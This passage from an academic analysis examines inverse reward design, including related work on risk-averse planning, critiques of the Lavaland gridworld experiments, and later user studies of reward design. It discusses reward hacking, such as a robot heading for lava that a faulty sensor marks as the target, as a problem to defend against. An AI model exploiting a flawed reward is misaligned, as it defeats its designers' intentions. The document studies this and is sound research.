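The weights can't be negative, so the designer has to say in advance whether each feature is good or bad. If she doesn't know, Syed and Schapire advise entering the feature twice, once with its sign reversed. Suppose that for Alice's robot, dirt is entered as bad and lava is entered both ways, and that the expert crossed six dirt cells and no lava. If the robot crosses one lava cell and two dirt cells, the opponent puts all the weight on the version that makes lava bad, and the robot scores −1. The detour over six dirt cells matches the expert and scores 0, so the robot takes it.

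The reference point that worked best in 2017 was the robot's behavior in training. With it, the robot maximizes the minimum, over the sampled weights w_i, of w_i · φ(ξ) − w_i · φ_p, where φ_p lists the features of its training path. Syed and Schapire's expression is the same, except that it uses the expert's path and all possible weights. *Inverse Reward Design* does not present this planning as new. It calls risk-averse planning "a rich field", cites Syed and Schapire's paper as an example of inverse reinforcement learning, and cites a 2008 paper by Syed, Michael Bowling and Schapire for a way to compute the path-wide rule.

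Syed and Schapire also have a more direct way of avoiding unfamiliar states. If the transition rule is unknown, they estimate it only for the states and actions that the expert visited often. They assume that everything else leads to a "dead state", which gives the apprentice a reason to stay where the expert has been.

Syed and Schapire's apprentice doesn't simply copy the expert. In a simulated highway test, one expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and collided 2.23 times per second. An earlier algorithm that matched the expert's features had just as many collisions. Syed and Schapire's apprentice had none, because its features were already defined so that collisions counted as bad. It also had none when there was no expert to watch.

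This is a game between a robot and an opponent who wants it to fail, whereas the players in CIRL are partners with the same reward. The robot's caution fits the game against an opponent much better.

### Minimizing regret instead

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Regan and Boutilier argued for minimizing the largest possible regret as a careful alternative to planning for the worst case when the reward is uncertain. A policy's regret under a candidate reward function is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for that function. The robot picks the policy whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest.

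| If lava is worth | Best route earns | Regret of crossing | Regret of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| +7 | +5 | 0 | 11 |
| Largest regret | | 6 | 11 |

This robot drives into the lava if it has to pick one route. When it can choose between routes at random, it crosses the lava with probability 11/17 (about 65%), which keeps its expected regret below 4 whatever the reward for lava. *Inverse Reward Design* tested a very similar approach, using all the available paths as the reference point, and that robot also crossed the lava.

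Regan and Boutilier's robot can also ask questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?" It asks about rewards that are very uncertain and that affect either its current plan or the alternative that would make it regret that plan most. In Alice's case, it could ask whether lava is worth at least −1.5, the midpoint of the range. With either answer, it would know which route to take.

They tested this on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the robot found an optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions, although about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, it asked about 12% of the rewards, while a worst-case planner that chose questions the same way asked about 68%. The method could ask the follow-up questions that *Inverse Reward Design* left to future work.

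Regan and Boutilier mention that the set of possible rewards could come from watching a user, as in inverse reinforcement learning. They also describe a 2007 method by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor that starts with a prior over rewards and plans for a low percentile instead of the worst case. Planning for a low percentile is close to taking the lowest reward in a sample, as the 2017 planner did.

### Reward uncertainty in *Concrete Problems*

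Amodei and colleagues published a paragraph on reward uncertainty in June 2016, seventeen months before *Inverse Reward Design*. They argue that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. An agent whose prior over reward functions reflects this might avoid large effects.

With a pessimistic enough prior about unfamiliar things, even a risk-neutral robot would go around the lava. The 2017 method didn't assume that unfamiliar things are usually bad, so the robot's caution had to come from the planning rule.

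The two proposals also guard against different things. Amodei and colleagues want the agent to avoid changing its surroundings, but a robot that drives across lava may change only its own position. *Inverse Reward Design* makes the robot avoid lava even then. However, if every route in training broke one vase, a robot that uses its training behavior as the reference point may break another on the new map, which the 2016 prior would discourage.

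Amodei and colleagues wrote that an agent needs a baseline for judging changes, and suggested a cautious but reliable policy. Doing nothing might not be safe, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box could cause an accident. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors likewise found that staying at the start was not the best baseline.

The 2016 paragraph gives no algorithm and doesn't treat the designer's stated reward function as evidence about the true one. By November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments for safety problems, was calling the use of the stated reward as evidence "reward uncertainty". So at least some researchers soon used the same name for that approach and the 2016 idea.

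### Ambiguity, conservative concepts and low impact

Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The agenda includes a problem very close to Alice's, which they explain with an old story about a neural network that was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognize brightness instead. Taylor and colleagues want a system that notices the gap in its training data and asks about it.

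Brightness and tank type, like Alice's two sensors, always agree in training, so the data can't show which one matters. Taylor and colleagues point out that a Bayesian classifier with the right variables could automatically become uncertain about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. The idea that training data should determine where a system is uncertain was therefore already in print in 2016, though for classifiers rather than written reward functions.

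They also discuss "knows what it knows" learning, a method from 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it says it doesn't know, and a person supplies the answer. Alice's three candidates disagree about lava, so such a learner would ask her. *Inverse Reward Design* says its system "knows-what-it-knows" about rewards, but does not cite the 2008 paper.

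Another item on the agenda, which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced, is how to train a classifier to form conservative concepts, which are useful but leave out very unusual examples. If a robot learned a conservative concept of safe ground from dirt and grass, the concept would leave out lava, and the robot would go around lava if it stayed on safe ground. It would then avoid the unfamiliar without inferring anything about rewards, but MIRI posed this as a research question and did not report a result.

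Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a manuscript dated 2015, give the agent the objective

U = u − μR

where u is its ordinary goal, R measures its impact on the world, and μ is the weight of that penalty. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the agent on. One version of R uses millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalizes the agent for changing their probabilities. Another takes a large set of utility functions and finds the biggest difference that switching the agent on makes to the expected value of any of them.

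That version resembles worst-case planning over rewards, but it penalizes improvements as much as harm. It also doesn't treat unfamiliar terrain differently. If the lava destroyed only the robot, the impact on the world might be small, and the penalty might not stop the robot from crossing.

### What inverse reward design added

In most of these methods, somebody has to specify what the robot is uncertain about. McMahan and colleagues need a list of costs, Regan and Boutilier start from a set of possible rewards, and Syed and Schapire need the sign of each feature. *Inverse Reward Design* calculates how uncertain the robot should be from the proxy, the training environment and a prior. The prior still has to contain suitable candidate rewards.

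This also lets evidence make the robot less cautious. Suppose that on the training map the robot could cross either three dirt cells, or one dirt cell and one lava cell, and that Alice's proxy led it over the lava. With the same six candidates and β = 1, the probability that lava is worth −10 falls from one third to about 0.0003. By contrast, Syed and Schapire's opponent can still choose any allowed weights, no matter how many demonstrations the apprentice has seen.

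A survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, has the same emphasis. It classifies inverse reward design as a way of updating the robot's model and describes how the robot treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations, but it doesn't mention the worst-case planner.

Amodei and colleagues had described side effects and reward hacking as separate problems. *Inverse Reward Design* handles both with one formula and no extra assumption about designers.

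### How novel was the avoidance?

The avoidance of unfamiliar states has a weak claim to being a new fact, if a new fact is one that nobody knew before. Nobody had run these particular simulations, but Regan and Boutilier had already warned that worst-case planning generally leads to conservative policies. By Lakatos's stricter standard, a worst-case planner avoiding terrain that might be terrible is close to being just another instance of a known pattern.

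By Musgrave's standard, whether the result is novel depends on which rival it is compared with. There is no reason to expect a robot that follows Alice's reward function literally to avoid unfamiliar states, so the result is novel compared with that robot. It is not novel compared with Syed and Schapire's rule, which gives a reason to expect avoidance and had been available for ten years.

The result isn't use-novel either. The lava problem appears on the first page of *Inverse Reward Design* as the reason for developing the method. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also chose their planning rule and reference point by testing them on versions of the side-effect and reward-hacking problems. The inference formula follows from Assumption 1, so they might well have reached it without thinking about lava, but the formula alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava.

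Nothing in the 2016 paper suggests that the lava problem was used to build CIRL, so the avoidance could be use-novel for CIRL itself if CIRL predicted it. But CIRL's theorem about acting alone implies that Alice's robot would cross the lava, so CIRL can't get credit for predicting the avoidance.

The method also covers reward hacking, and using one inference for both problems is simpler. Carrier gives a hypothesis more credit if it explains a further, independent fact that its rival cannot. But the two problems aren't very independent, since in both cases the robot is unsure because the candidate rewards differ by the same amount on every training path. Reward hacking isn't use-novel either, because it was also part of the motivation and the trial.

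Syed and Schapire's rule can also handle the two sensors. Suppose the designer enters each sensor's target reading as a good feature, and the real target is no farther away than it was in training. The strange cell has only one of the two readings, so the opponent puts all the weight on the missing one and the robot scores −1. Going to the real target scores 0, so the rule also sends the robot there, although Syed and Schapire didn't discuss reward hacking.

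The more original prediction made in 2017 is that how cautious a robot is with a given written reward function should depend on where its designer tested it. Suppose Alice gives lava a weight of 0. Her robot should take the detour around lava if her training map had none, but cross it if she had watched the robot cross lava on that map and kept the weight.

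## What the 2017 gridworld experiments tested

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found that a robot that used their inference and planned for the worst case touched lava less often than one that took the proxy reward literally. They did not test whether a robot's caution depends on where its designer tried out her reward function, because none of their training maps contained lava. How much the result supports the method depends on what they measured and which other robots they left out of the comparison.

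### Lavaland

The experiments used Lavaland, a simulated grid on which the robot can move north, south, east or west. Each cell is dirt, grass, target or lava. The true reward encourages the robot to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The ratio of dirt to grass was the same in both, so a test map resembled a training map with 5% of its cells replaced by lava.

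A program generated the maps at random, favoring those whose neighboring cells had the same terrain and penalizing those that differed from the intended proportions of each type. The terrain therefore tends to form patches, and every test map has a similar amount of lava.

The only measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched at least one lava cell. *Inverse Reward Design* justifies this measure by saying that a conservative robot should avoid kinds of cell it has never seen. But a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. The paper doesn't report how often the robots reached the target, how long their routes were or how much true reward they earned. The test maps also contained no unfamiliar terrain that was harmless or valuable, so the robots could not be penalized for avoiding unfamiliar terrain.

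A robot that ignored lava would also have missed it by chance in many runs. If the lava cells were scattered independently, a route of ten cells would touch lava about 40% of the time, and a route of twenty cells about 64%. Both figures would be lower with the lava in patches.

### Two conditions with a ready-made lava feature

In the side-effect condition, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, although the designer does not consider lava. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has six features, three from each of two sensors. The sensors disagree only about lava, which one of them labels as target.

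*Inverse Reward Design* calls these conditions proofs of concept and admits that they are unrealistic, since a designer who forgot that lava exists would be unlikely to have built a lava detector.

Both conditions used a proxy reward drawn at random from the possible weights, so nobody could have picked a proxy that suited the method. If the draw also covered the weight on lava, some proxies would have penalized lava by chance, and the literal robot would have avoided it in those runs.

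### Two conditions without one

In the harder conditions, the robot receives 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain label. The numbers are drawn from a normal distribution whose averages and spread depend on the terrain. The designer wants target cells to be worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and has no value in mind for lava. She has to turn these values into a reward function that the robot can compute from the 50 numbers. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tried two ways of doing this.

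The raw-observation condition used linear regression on 1,000 sampled examples of dirt, grass and target cells to find the 50 weights that best reproduced the intended values. In the classifier condition, a program first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended only on that label.

A smaller version shows how a robot can avoid lava without a feature for it. Suppose each cell is described by only three numbers: brightness, greenness and heat. Dirt, grass and target cells all have a heat of about 0, while lava has a heat of 5. The examples contain no lava, so heat doesn't help the regression fit them and gets a weight near 0. The value of lava then depends on its brightness and greenness. If lava is as bright as the target, the literal robot may head straight for it.

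A robot that uses inverse reward design also considers weights of −2 and +2 on heat, because they would have led to the same behavior in training. These weights change the value of a lava cell by −10 and +10, respectively, but do not change the value of familiar terrains. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore goes around the lava.

Having 50 numbers may make it easier for the robot to notice a new terrain. The average readings for three familiar terrains span at most three dimensions, which leaves at least 47 in which a new terrain could stand out. Lava with randomly chosen averages would almost certainly stand out in some of them. Lava with averages very close to dirt's would have been a harder test.

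### The results

The experiment compared the literal robot with two versions of inverse reward design, one for each way of approximating the normalizing term.

| Condition | Information about each cell | Proxy reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A feature for each terrain, including lava | Random weights | Inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors | Random weights | Inverse reward design went less often to the cells that looked like the target |
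| Raw observations | 50 numbers | Weights from a regression | Much the same as in the simple conditions |
| Classifier features | 50 numbers, which a program reduces to a label | Intended values attached to the labels | Every method did worse |

The paper and Hadfield-Menell's thesis give the percentages only in a bar chart. The chart's scale runs to 0.4 for the two simple conditions and to 0.8 for the two harder ones. So even the literal robot seems to have missed the lava in more than half of its runs in the simple conditions, which is about what one would expect by chance on maps with so little lava.

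A reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* asked what the chart's error bars meant. The published text doesn't explain them or give the number of runs, which affects how easily chance could explain the results. Suppose the literal robot touched lava in 8 of 20 runs and the cautious robot in 2 of 20. If both were equally likely to touch lava, chance would give the cautious robot at least this large an advantage about 3% of the time. If the counts were 80 and 20 out of 200 runs each, we could practically rule out chance.

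The literal robot did worse with the classifier because the classifier has no label for lava and must assign it one of its three other labels. On a map of 100 cells, about five would be lava. If the classifier labeled each of them at random, there would be an 87% chance that it labeled at least one as target. One such mistake can be enough to draw the literal robot into the lava.

Inverse reward design did worse for a different reason. Its candidate rewards are weighted sums of the 50 numbers, but the designer's proxy depends on labels, which are not weighted sums of those numbers. The robot therefore has to find a weighted sum that roughly reproduces the behavior the labels led to, and also work out how uncertain it should be about the weights. With raw observations, the proxy is a weighted sum too, so finding a match is much easier.

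*Inverse Reward Design* describes the avoidance of unfamiliar states as reliable only for simple problems with a feature for each terrain. It calls the results encouraging but notes that real problems rarely have such convenient features.

### Choosing the planner

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors ran an internal comparison of six planners, which combined the path-wide and stepwise rules with three reference points. The comparison used the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks, which then became the simple conditions of the main experiment.

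When the best of several methods is picked after a trial, its trial score tends to overstate its performance. Suppose all six planners would touch lava 20% of the time in the long run, and each gets 50 trial runs. The lowest rate among the six would average about 13%. The planner with that rate would still average 20% on new runs, so the main experiment avoids this bias if it used new maps.

The planner would still suit this kind of task on new maps. Setting the reference point to the robot's behavior in training gave the best results, which the paper attributes to the similarity between the training and test maps. Even with lava on the map, the robot could usually find a route like the ones it had taken in training. If lava lay across every route, the robot could not copy its training behavior, and another reference point might give better results.

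The harder conditions are a fairer test of the planner because they weren't used to choose it. The planner worked well with raw observations and less well with classifier features. But the training and test maps in the harder conditions also differed only by a little lava, so the results don't show whether the reference point would work on less similar maps.

### The robots that were missing

Unlike the literal robot, the cautious robot infers a posterior from the proxy and plans for the worst case. The experiment always changed these two features together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

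The experiments did not include a robot that used the same posterior but planned for the average reward. In the side-effect condition, such a robot would probably have touched lava about as often as one that gave lava its average value under the prior, because the training map provides no evidence about lava. It might have done better in the reward-hacking condition, since averaging was enough to send the robot to the real target in the earlier two-sensor example.

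The assistance-game framework recommends planning for the average in this situation, so the result would have fitted the framework much better if a robot that planned this way had avoided lava as often as the cautious robot in both conditions. Ratner and colleagues later planned for the average with a posterior of this kind, and Liampas compared both types of planner on the same posterior.

The experiments also didn't include a robot that plans for the worst case without learning anything about rewards from the training map. Suppose such a robot treats −10, 0 and +7 as possible rewards for each of dirt, grass and lava, independently of one another, and uses the stepwise rule with its training behavior as the reference point. In Alice's example, it drove over six dirt cells in training, so it compares every cell with dirt.

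| Terrain | Worst case compared with dirt, after inverse reward design | Worst case compared with dirt, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | −2 | −17 |
| Lava | −9 | −17 |

Both robots go around the lava if they can reach the target over dirt. The robot that uses inverse reward design treats grass as at most 2 points worse than dirt. The other robot avoids grass as strongly as lava, although Alice gave grass a penalty of only 3 and would be happy for the robot to take a good shortcut across it. The experiment measured only the share of runs that touch lava, so it could not have distinguished these two robots.

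The robot that learned nothing about rewards still uses the training map to look up where it drove. If we also remove this lookup and use the start state as the reference point, every cell has a worst case of −10. The route over one lava cell and two dirt cells then scores −30, and the detour over six dirt cells scores −60, so the robot drives through the lava.

In this example, the robot needs some information from the training map to avoid lava, but a record of its own route is enough. Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that when training behavior is the reference, the planner in a sense falls back on the imitation method of Syed, Bowling and Schapire. A comparison that also measured true reward could have shown how much the Bayesian inference adds.

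The experiment could also have tested the method's most distinctive prediction by varying the training map while keeping the proxy the same. A robot that follows its proxy literally would behave the same way whether or not Alice had tested it on lava. So would a robot that was equally uncertain about every terrain and used the start state as its reference.

### The missing designer

*Inverse Reward Design* introduces Alice as someone who writes a proxy reward that works well in training, but nobody in the experiment, human or simulated, chose a proxy by seeing how well it worked. The researchers drew proxies at random in the simple conditions and picked sensible values themselves in the harder ones.

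The share of runs that touch lava doesn't show whether Assumption 1 is true. A random proxy might give grass a higher reward than dirt. The robot would then infer that Alice likes grass and take a grassy route around the lava. That run would count as a success, even though the true reward penalizes grass.

A more thorough simulation would start with a true reward and have a program choose proxies with exactly the probabilities that Assumption 1 gives. This could show whether the robot recovers the designer's goals when its model of her is right. If the robot didn't, the cause would have to be a mistake in the mathematics or the code, or approximations that were too rough.

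Success with a simulated designer would provide no evidence about real designers. Programmers could make the test harder by having the simulated designer make mistakes that the robot doesn't expect, which would show how much error the method can tolerate in the robot's model of the designer. A reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* wanted to see the method tested on a real task with a reward designed by a human.

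### How severe was the test?

In Mayo's sense, a test is severe if a false claim would probably have failed it, so the answer depends on the claim.

The experiments tested whether someone could turn the method into a program that avoids lava, and the attempt might well have failed. The first version of risk-averse planning did fail, and the choice of rule and reference point substantially affected the results. The test became easier to pass after the method's inventors adjusted it to these tasks, but success was still not guaranteed, especially with raw observations.

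The gridworld experiments were a weak test of the claim that the robot avoids the lava because it infers the designer's goals. A robot could have passed without inferring anything about those goals, even by standing still.

Several outcomes could have counted against inverse reward design. If the cautious robot had entered the lava as often as the literal one, there would have been an error in the derivation or the program, but supporters could have blamed the sampling and repaired it without giving up Assumption 1. The 2017 experiments could not have produced two outcomes that would have been harder to explain away. One was a robot that earned just as much true reward without the inference, and the other was a robot that still avoided lava after its designer had tested it on lava and left the weight at 0.

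It is hard to think of a result in Lavaland that would have counted against CIRL. CIRL's theorem about acting alone implies that a robot should plan for the average reward, and no robot in the experiment combined that with uncertainty about the reward. If the cautious robot had driven into the lava, a defender of CIRL could have replied that the framework doesn't require planning for the worst case. For the same reason, when the robot avoids the lava, its success can't be credited to CIRL. A fair test would compare how people fare with a robot that plays the assistance game well and with other robots.

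### The case for a proof of concept

These are demanding standards for a paper that introduced a new problem. One reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* thought the toy worlds were suitable for illustration and the experiments were correctly executed, and recommended acceptance. Another pointed out that the test problems had been "designed specifically to investigate the IRD problem", which is a good reason to use them first. In a simulation, researchers know which cells are lava and can repeatedly send a robot into them without losing it.

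The experiments also showed that rough approximations of a very hard calculation can be good enough to change what a robot does, which no one could have determined from the formula alone.

Building the robot also revealed things that were not obvious from the formula, such as the need for a reference point and the problems labels cause. Both findings are useful to anyone who wants to build such a robot, whether or not they accept the assistance-game framework.

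The caption to the results describes "generic incentives" to avoid novel states, which is broader than what the experiments tested. The robots met only one unfamiliar terrain, which was always harmful, on maps that otherwise closely resembled the training maps.

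## Later tests with simulated and human designers

The 2017 experiment always used the inference and worst-case planning together, and nobody chose a proxy reward by watching how well it worked. Researchers have since tested the inference several times, with both simulated and human designers. They have rarely tested worst-case planning, although it kept the robot out of the lava in the 2017 experiment.

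### One reward function for each environment

In 2018, Ratner and colleagues tried the inference on reward functions written by people. They wanted to make reward design easier, not to make robots cautious. A designer who needs one function for five maps often makes the robot's behavior worse on one map while fixing it on another, so Ratner and colleagues let designers write a separate function for each map.

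Thirty people recruited online tried both ways of working. They used sliders to set the weights for five kinds of terrain, and no single map contained all five. The researchers then measured the robot's regret on 100 new maps. Another 60 people did a similar task with a simulated robot arm, choosing how much weight to give its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two experiments, writing separate functions took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. People also found it easier, and in the gridworlds they gave it an average rating of 5.49 for speed and ease, compared with 2.35 for the other method.

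These figures combine the benefit of writing separate functions with the benefit of treating functions as evidence, because the robot took the single function literally but used the separate ones as evidence. Ratner and colleagues added a comparison in which the robot also treated the single function as evidence. In the gridworlds, this reduced the robot's regret, though separate functions still did better. I find this the paper's most useful result for judging the inference, because the same human-written functions worked better when the robot treated them as evidence. The paper shows the size of the improvement only in a chart and reports no statistical test of it.

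The robot planned for the average reward, so in Alice's example it would have crossed the lava. Ratner and colleagues mention risk-averse planning as an alternative but did not try it. They also don't describe any terrain that appeared only on the test maps.

The researchers chose a hidden true reward, showed participants the path it led to on each map, and asked them to write a function that produced the same path. This let the researchers calculate regret and removed differences of taste. But it also made Assumption 1 easier to satisfy, because participants could see what good behavior looked like. Copying a path doesn't test for Alice's problem, which was that she never thought of lava.

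Three further gridworld studies, with 80 people each, tested when the method helps. On average, designing separate reward functions took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains, and the two approaches did about equally well when each map contained only two or all five.

One of these studies varied how many reward functions would produce the displayed path. When many would, people finished sooner, but the robot's regret on new maps was higher because the path gave less information about the true reward. Alice's dirt route is an extreme case, because it would be the same for any value of lava. The study's result, which concerns the robot's regret and not its caution, supports the idea that what a robot can learn from a reward function depends on where the designer tested it.

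### Asking the designer for more

Plain inverse reward design learns mainly which behavior is best on the training map. Mindermann and colleagues let the robot pick a small set of reward functions and ask the designer which one works best. Sometimes every function in the set leads to flawed behavior, and the robot then learns from her answer which flaw is worse.

The tests used two simulated tasks. In one, the robot chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, it moved around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, approaching the hot ones and avoiding the cold ones. The robot learned in one environment, then planned for the average reward in 100 others, where it was scored on its regret.

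Small sets, even randomly chosen ones, gave lower regret than plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing sets by how much the designer's answer would teach the robot helped further, and the robot often recovered the true reward completely. Plain inverse reward design did better on the first question, because the designer could choose from every available function, but it remained too uncertain to generalize well even after 20 repetitions. This uncertainty is a drawback for a robot that plans for the average, although it made the cautious robot of 2017 take the detour.

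The simulated designers chose their answers with exactly the probabilities in Assumption 1, and the robot's inference used their true value of β, 0.5. This check, which the Lavaland experiment had lacked, shows that the robot can infer a designer's goals when its model of her is right.

Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that questions about one training environment cannot reveal the value of a feature missing from it, such as lava. They suggest designing new environments to solve this problem.

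In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the robot propose the environments. In their simplified driving simulation, a car had to merge into the left lane without hitting other cars or obstacles. The reward function had six features, including speed, control effort and distance from other vehicles. After each version of the function, the robot picked the traffic scene it expected to learn the most from, and the designer wrote a function that worked in that scene.

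He and Dragan used simulated designers to compare this method with choosing scenes at random and with choosing those that looked hardest, where cars and obstacles were closest. They started from six different scenes. The robot that picked its own scenes had the lowest regret (p < 0.05). It also did better than a robot that took the designer's latest function literally, which again supports the inference. Some of the scenes it picked looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function caused a crash.

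He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write reward functions for the driving the experts preferred. This task is closer to real design than copying a displayed path, but it has no known true reward to measure regret against, so they counted violations of seven rules, which covered such things as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The scenes the robot proposed led to functions with the fewest violations on average. The experts also judged that these scenes exposed more bad behavior than the hard-looking ones.

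The robot could choose only from scenes that the researchers' simulator could generate. He and Dragan warn that if the real world differs greatly from the development scenes, the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated. If Alice had forgotten about lava, such a robot could show her a patch of it, but only if the simulator included lava.

In both methods, the robot gets more information from people, as the assistance-game framework recommends, and neither uses worst-case planning.

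### Cautious and average-reward planners compared

Liampas, who was not part of the original group, did compare planners. His robot moved around 12-by-12 grids and asked a simulated designer questions like those of Mindermann and colleagues, but about several maps at a time. After each batch of maps, he gave the same posterior to a planner that maximized average reward and to a cautious one, so the two differed only in their planning rule.

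He tested four cautious planners. Two used the stepwise worst case, with samples of 10 and 100 reward functions. The other two used his variance penalty, with the multiplier k set to 1 and 100. The variance penalty with k set to 1 did better than the other three, including the 2017 rule, at both reducing variance and limiting regret.

While the robot was unsure of the true reward, the mild penalty made it take very safe routes that earned much less than the average-reward planner's. Most of this loss disappeared once the robot was nearly certain what the designer wanted. With a penalty of 100, or with the worst case of 100 samples, the robot stayed near its starting point on the map Liampas shows.

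The robot gives certainty so much weight that it ignores its goal and stays in states it rates as safe. Liampas calls this "blindness to success." He adds that a robot with a large enough penalty on uncertainty might even choose a harmful action because the result was certain. As he describes them, his planners score each state directly, without the reference point that was so important in the 2017 paper. This may explain some of the excessive caution.

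In another experiment, each of six batches of maps introduced new features. While the robot was very uncertain, the variance of its total reward was almost half as large with cautious planning as with average-reward planning. Of the later results, this is the closest to the lava case, but it's a weak test because the variance comes from the robot's own beliefs, and a planner that penalizes variance should reduce it even if those beliefs are wrong. Liampas doesn't report how often the robot entered cells with the new features with either kind of planning, or whether those features were harmful.

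| Study | 2017 authors involved | Who chose the rewards | How the robot planned | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratner and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell and Dragan | People copying a displayed path | Average reward | Time, ease and regret |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell | Simulated designers | Average reward | Regret and remaining uncertainty |
| He and Dragan | Dragan | Simulated designers and 14 experts | Average reward in the simulations | Regret and rule violations |
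| Liampas | None | Simulated designers | Average reward, worst case and variance penalties | Regret and variance |

The inference has the most support, while only Liampas tested cautious planning. None of the four studies repeated the Lavaland experiment or counted visits to terrain missing from training. Three of the four share at least one author with the 2017 paper.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrations, does include an example of a robot avoiding an unknown tile. The robot knows the reward of every tile on a small grid except one, which is on the shortest path to the goal. The robot's prior for that tile's reward has a mean of −1, the same as for Alice's lava, and a standard deviation of 10.

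When the robot maximizes the average score, it goes through the unknown tile, because that averages 8.0 and going around averages 5.2. When it maximizes the average minus two standard deviations, using the same posterior, the score for going through drops to 2.7 and it goes around. This is a single example in which the researchers added the uncertainty by hand, but it reproduces the pattern without a written reward function or any model of a designer.

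### How people write reward functions

Assumption 1 describes people, so simulated designers can't confirm it. Part of it is well supported, namely that designers adjust a reward function until the robot behaves well where they test it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their reward functions. Researchers responded for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

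A robot also needs to know the training environment and how the designer's robot planned or learned in it. That information may be hard to find. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* closely examined ten driving papers and found that only one thoroughly described the reward function and the rest of the learning problem. For the other nine, the missing details had to come from correspondence with their authors.

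Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design rewards for a version of Singh and colleagues' simulated animal, which needs to avoid hunger but can't eat while it is thirsty. The experts chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and those whose animals did best earned a bonus.

The final reward functions made the intended behavior optimal in 83% of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One expert's function gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under that function was to stay hungry and keep collecting the 0.5. Booth and colleagues think such failures support treating written rewards as observations of what a designer wants.

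I agree with them about that general premise, but the results don't fit the details of Assumption 1 as well. The experts had not designed only for the easy layouts. The program chose a new layout each time they trained an animal, and each expert had to train at least three animals. If all layouts were equally likely, one in three had food and water in opposite corners, so we would expect at most about 30% of the experts never to have seen such a layout. Yet 53% submitted functions that failed there, so some had probably trained an animal on a difficult layout without noticing the problem.

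One possible reason is that a learning algorithm doesn't always find the best policy for the function it gets. An animal might keep looking for food even though its reward function favored staying at the water, so the expert would see nothing wrong. A robot that assumed perfect planning would then infer from the function that she had been happy for the animal to stay hungry.

How well a reward function works can depend heavily on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained simulated animals with the same reward function but different discount factors, which determine how much future rewards count. Over 400,000 training steps, the animals were free of hunger for about 94,000 steps with a factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with a factor of 0.99. The experts often chose functions that suited their own algorithm. Among 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked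 in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected another function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

Most of the experts (83%) also made the mistake of choosing the numbers by ranking how good each state was, without working out what an animal would do to collect the most reward over time. One expert gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this function, the best policy was to drink forever. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards add up.

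Designers who share a habit of ranking states may repeat the same error on every map, whereas Assumption 1 describes random, independent mistakes. But the habit also means that the weights Alice writes for terrain outside her training map, which the 2017 model ignores, can be good evidence of what she wants.

Designers also need to know what behavior a reward function will produce. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners pairs of functions for the hungry animal, along with an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs, and asked them to pick the function that better matched the expert's preferences. When they saw only the two functions, they picked the one that trained better animals 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking,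 they were right 93% of the time.

Under Assumption 1, a designer choosing between two proxies picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference in true reward. A success rate of 65% implies that βd is about 0.6, and 93% implies about 2.6. If the pairs were equally difficult, the score had the same effect as making β four times as large. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that β depends on a designer's tools as well as her skill. A robot that assumes a fixed β could be far too confident in a function that Alice wrote without being able to test it.

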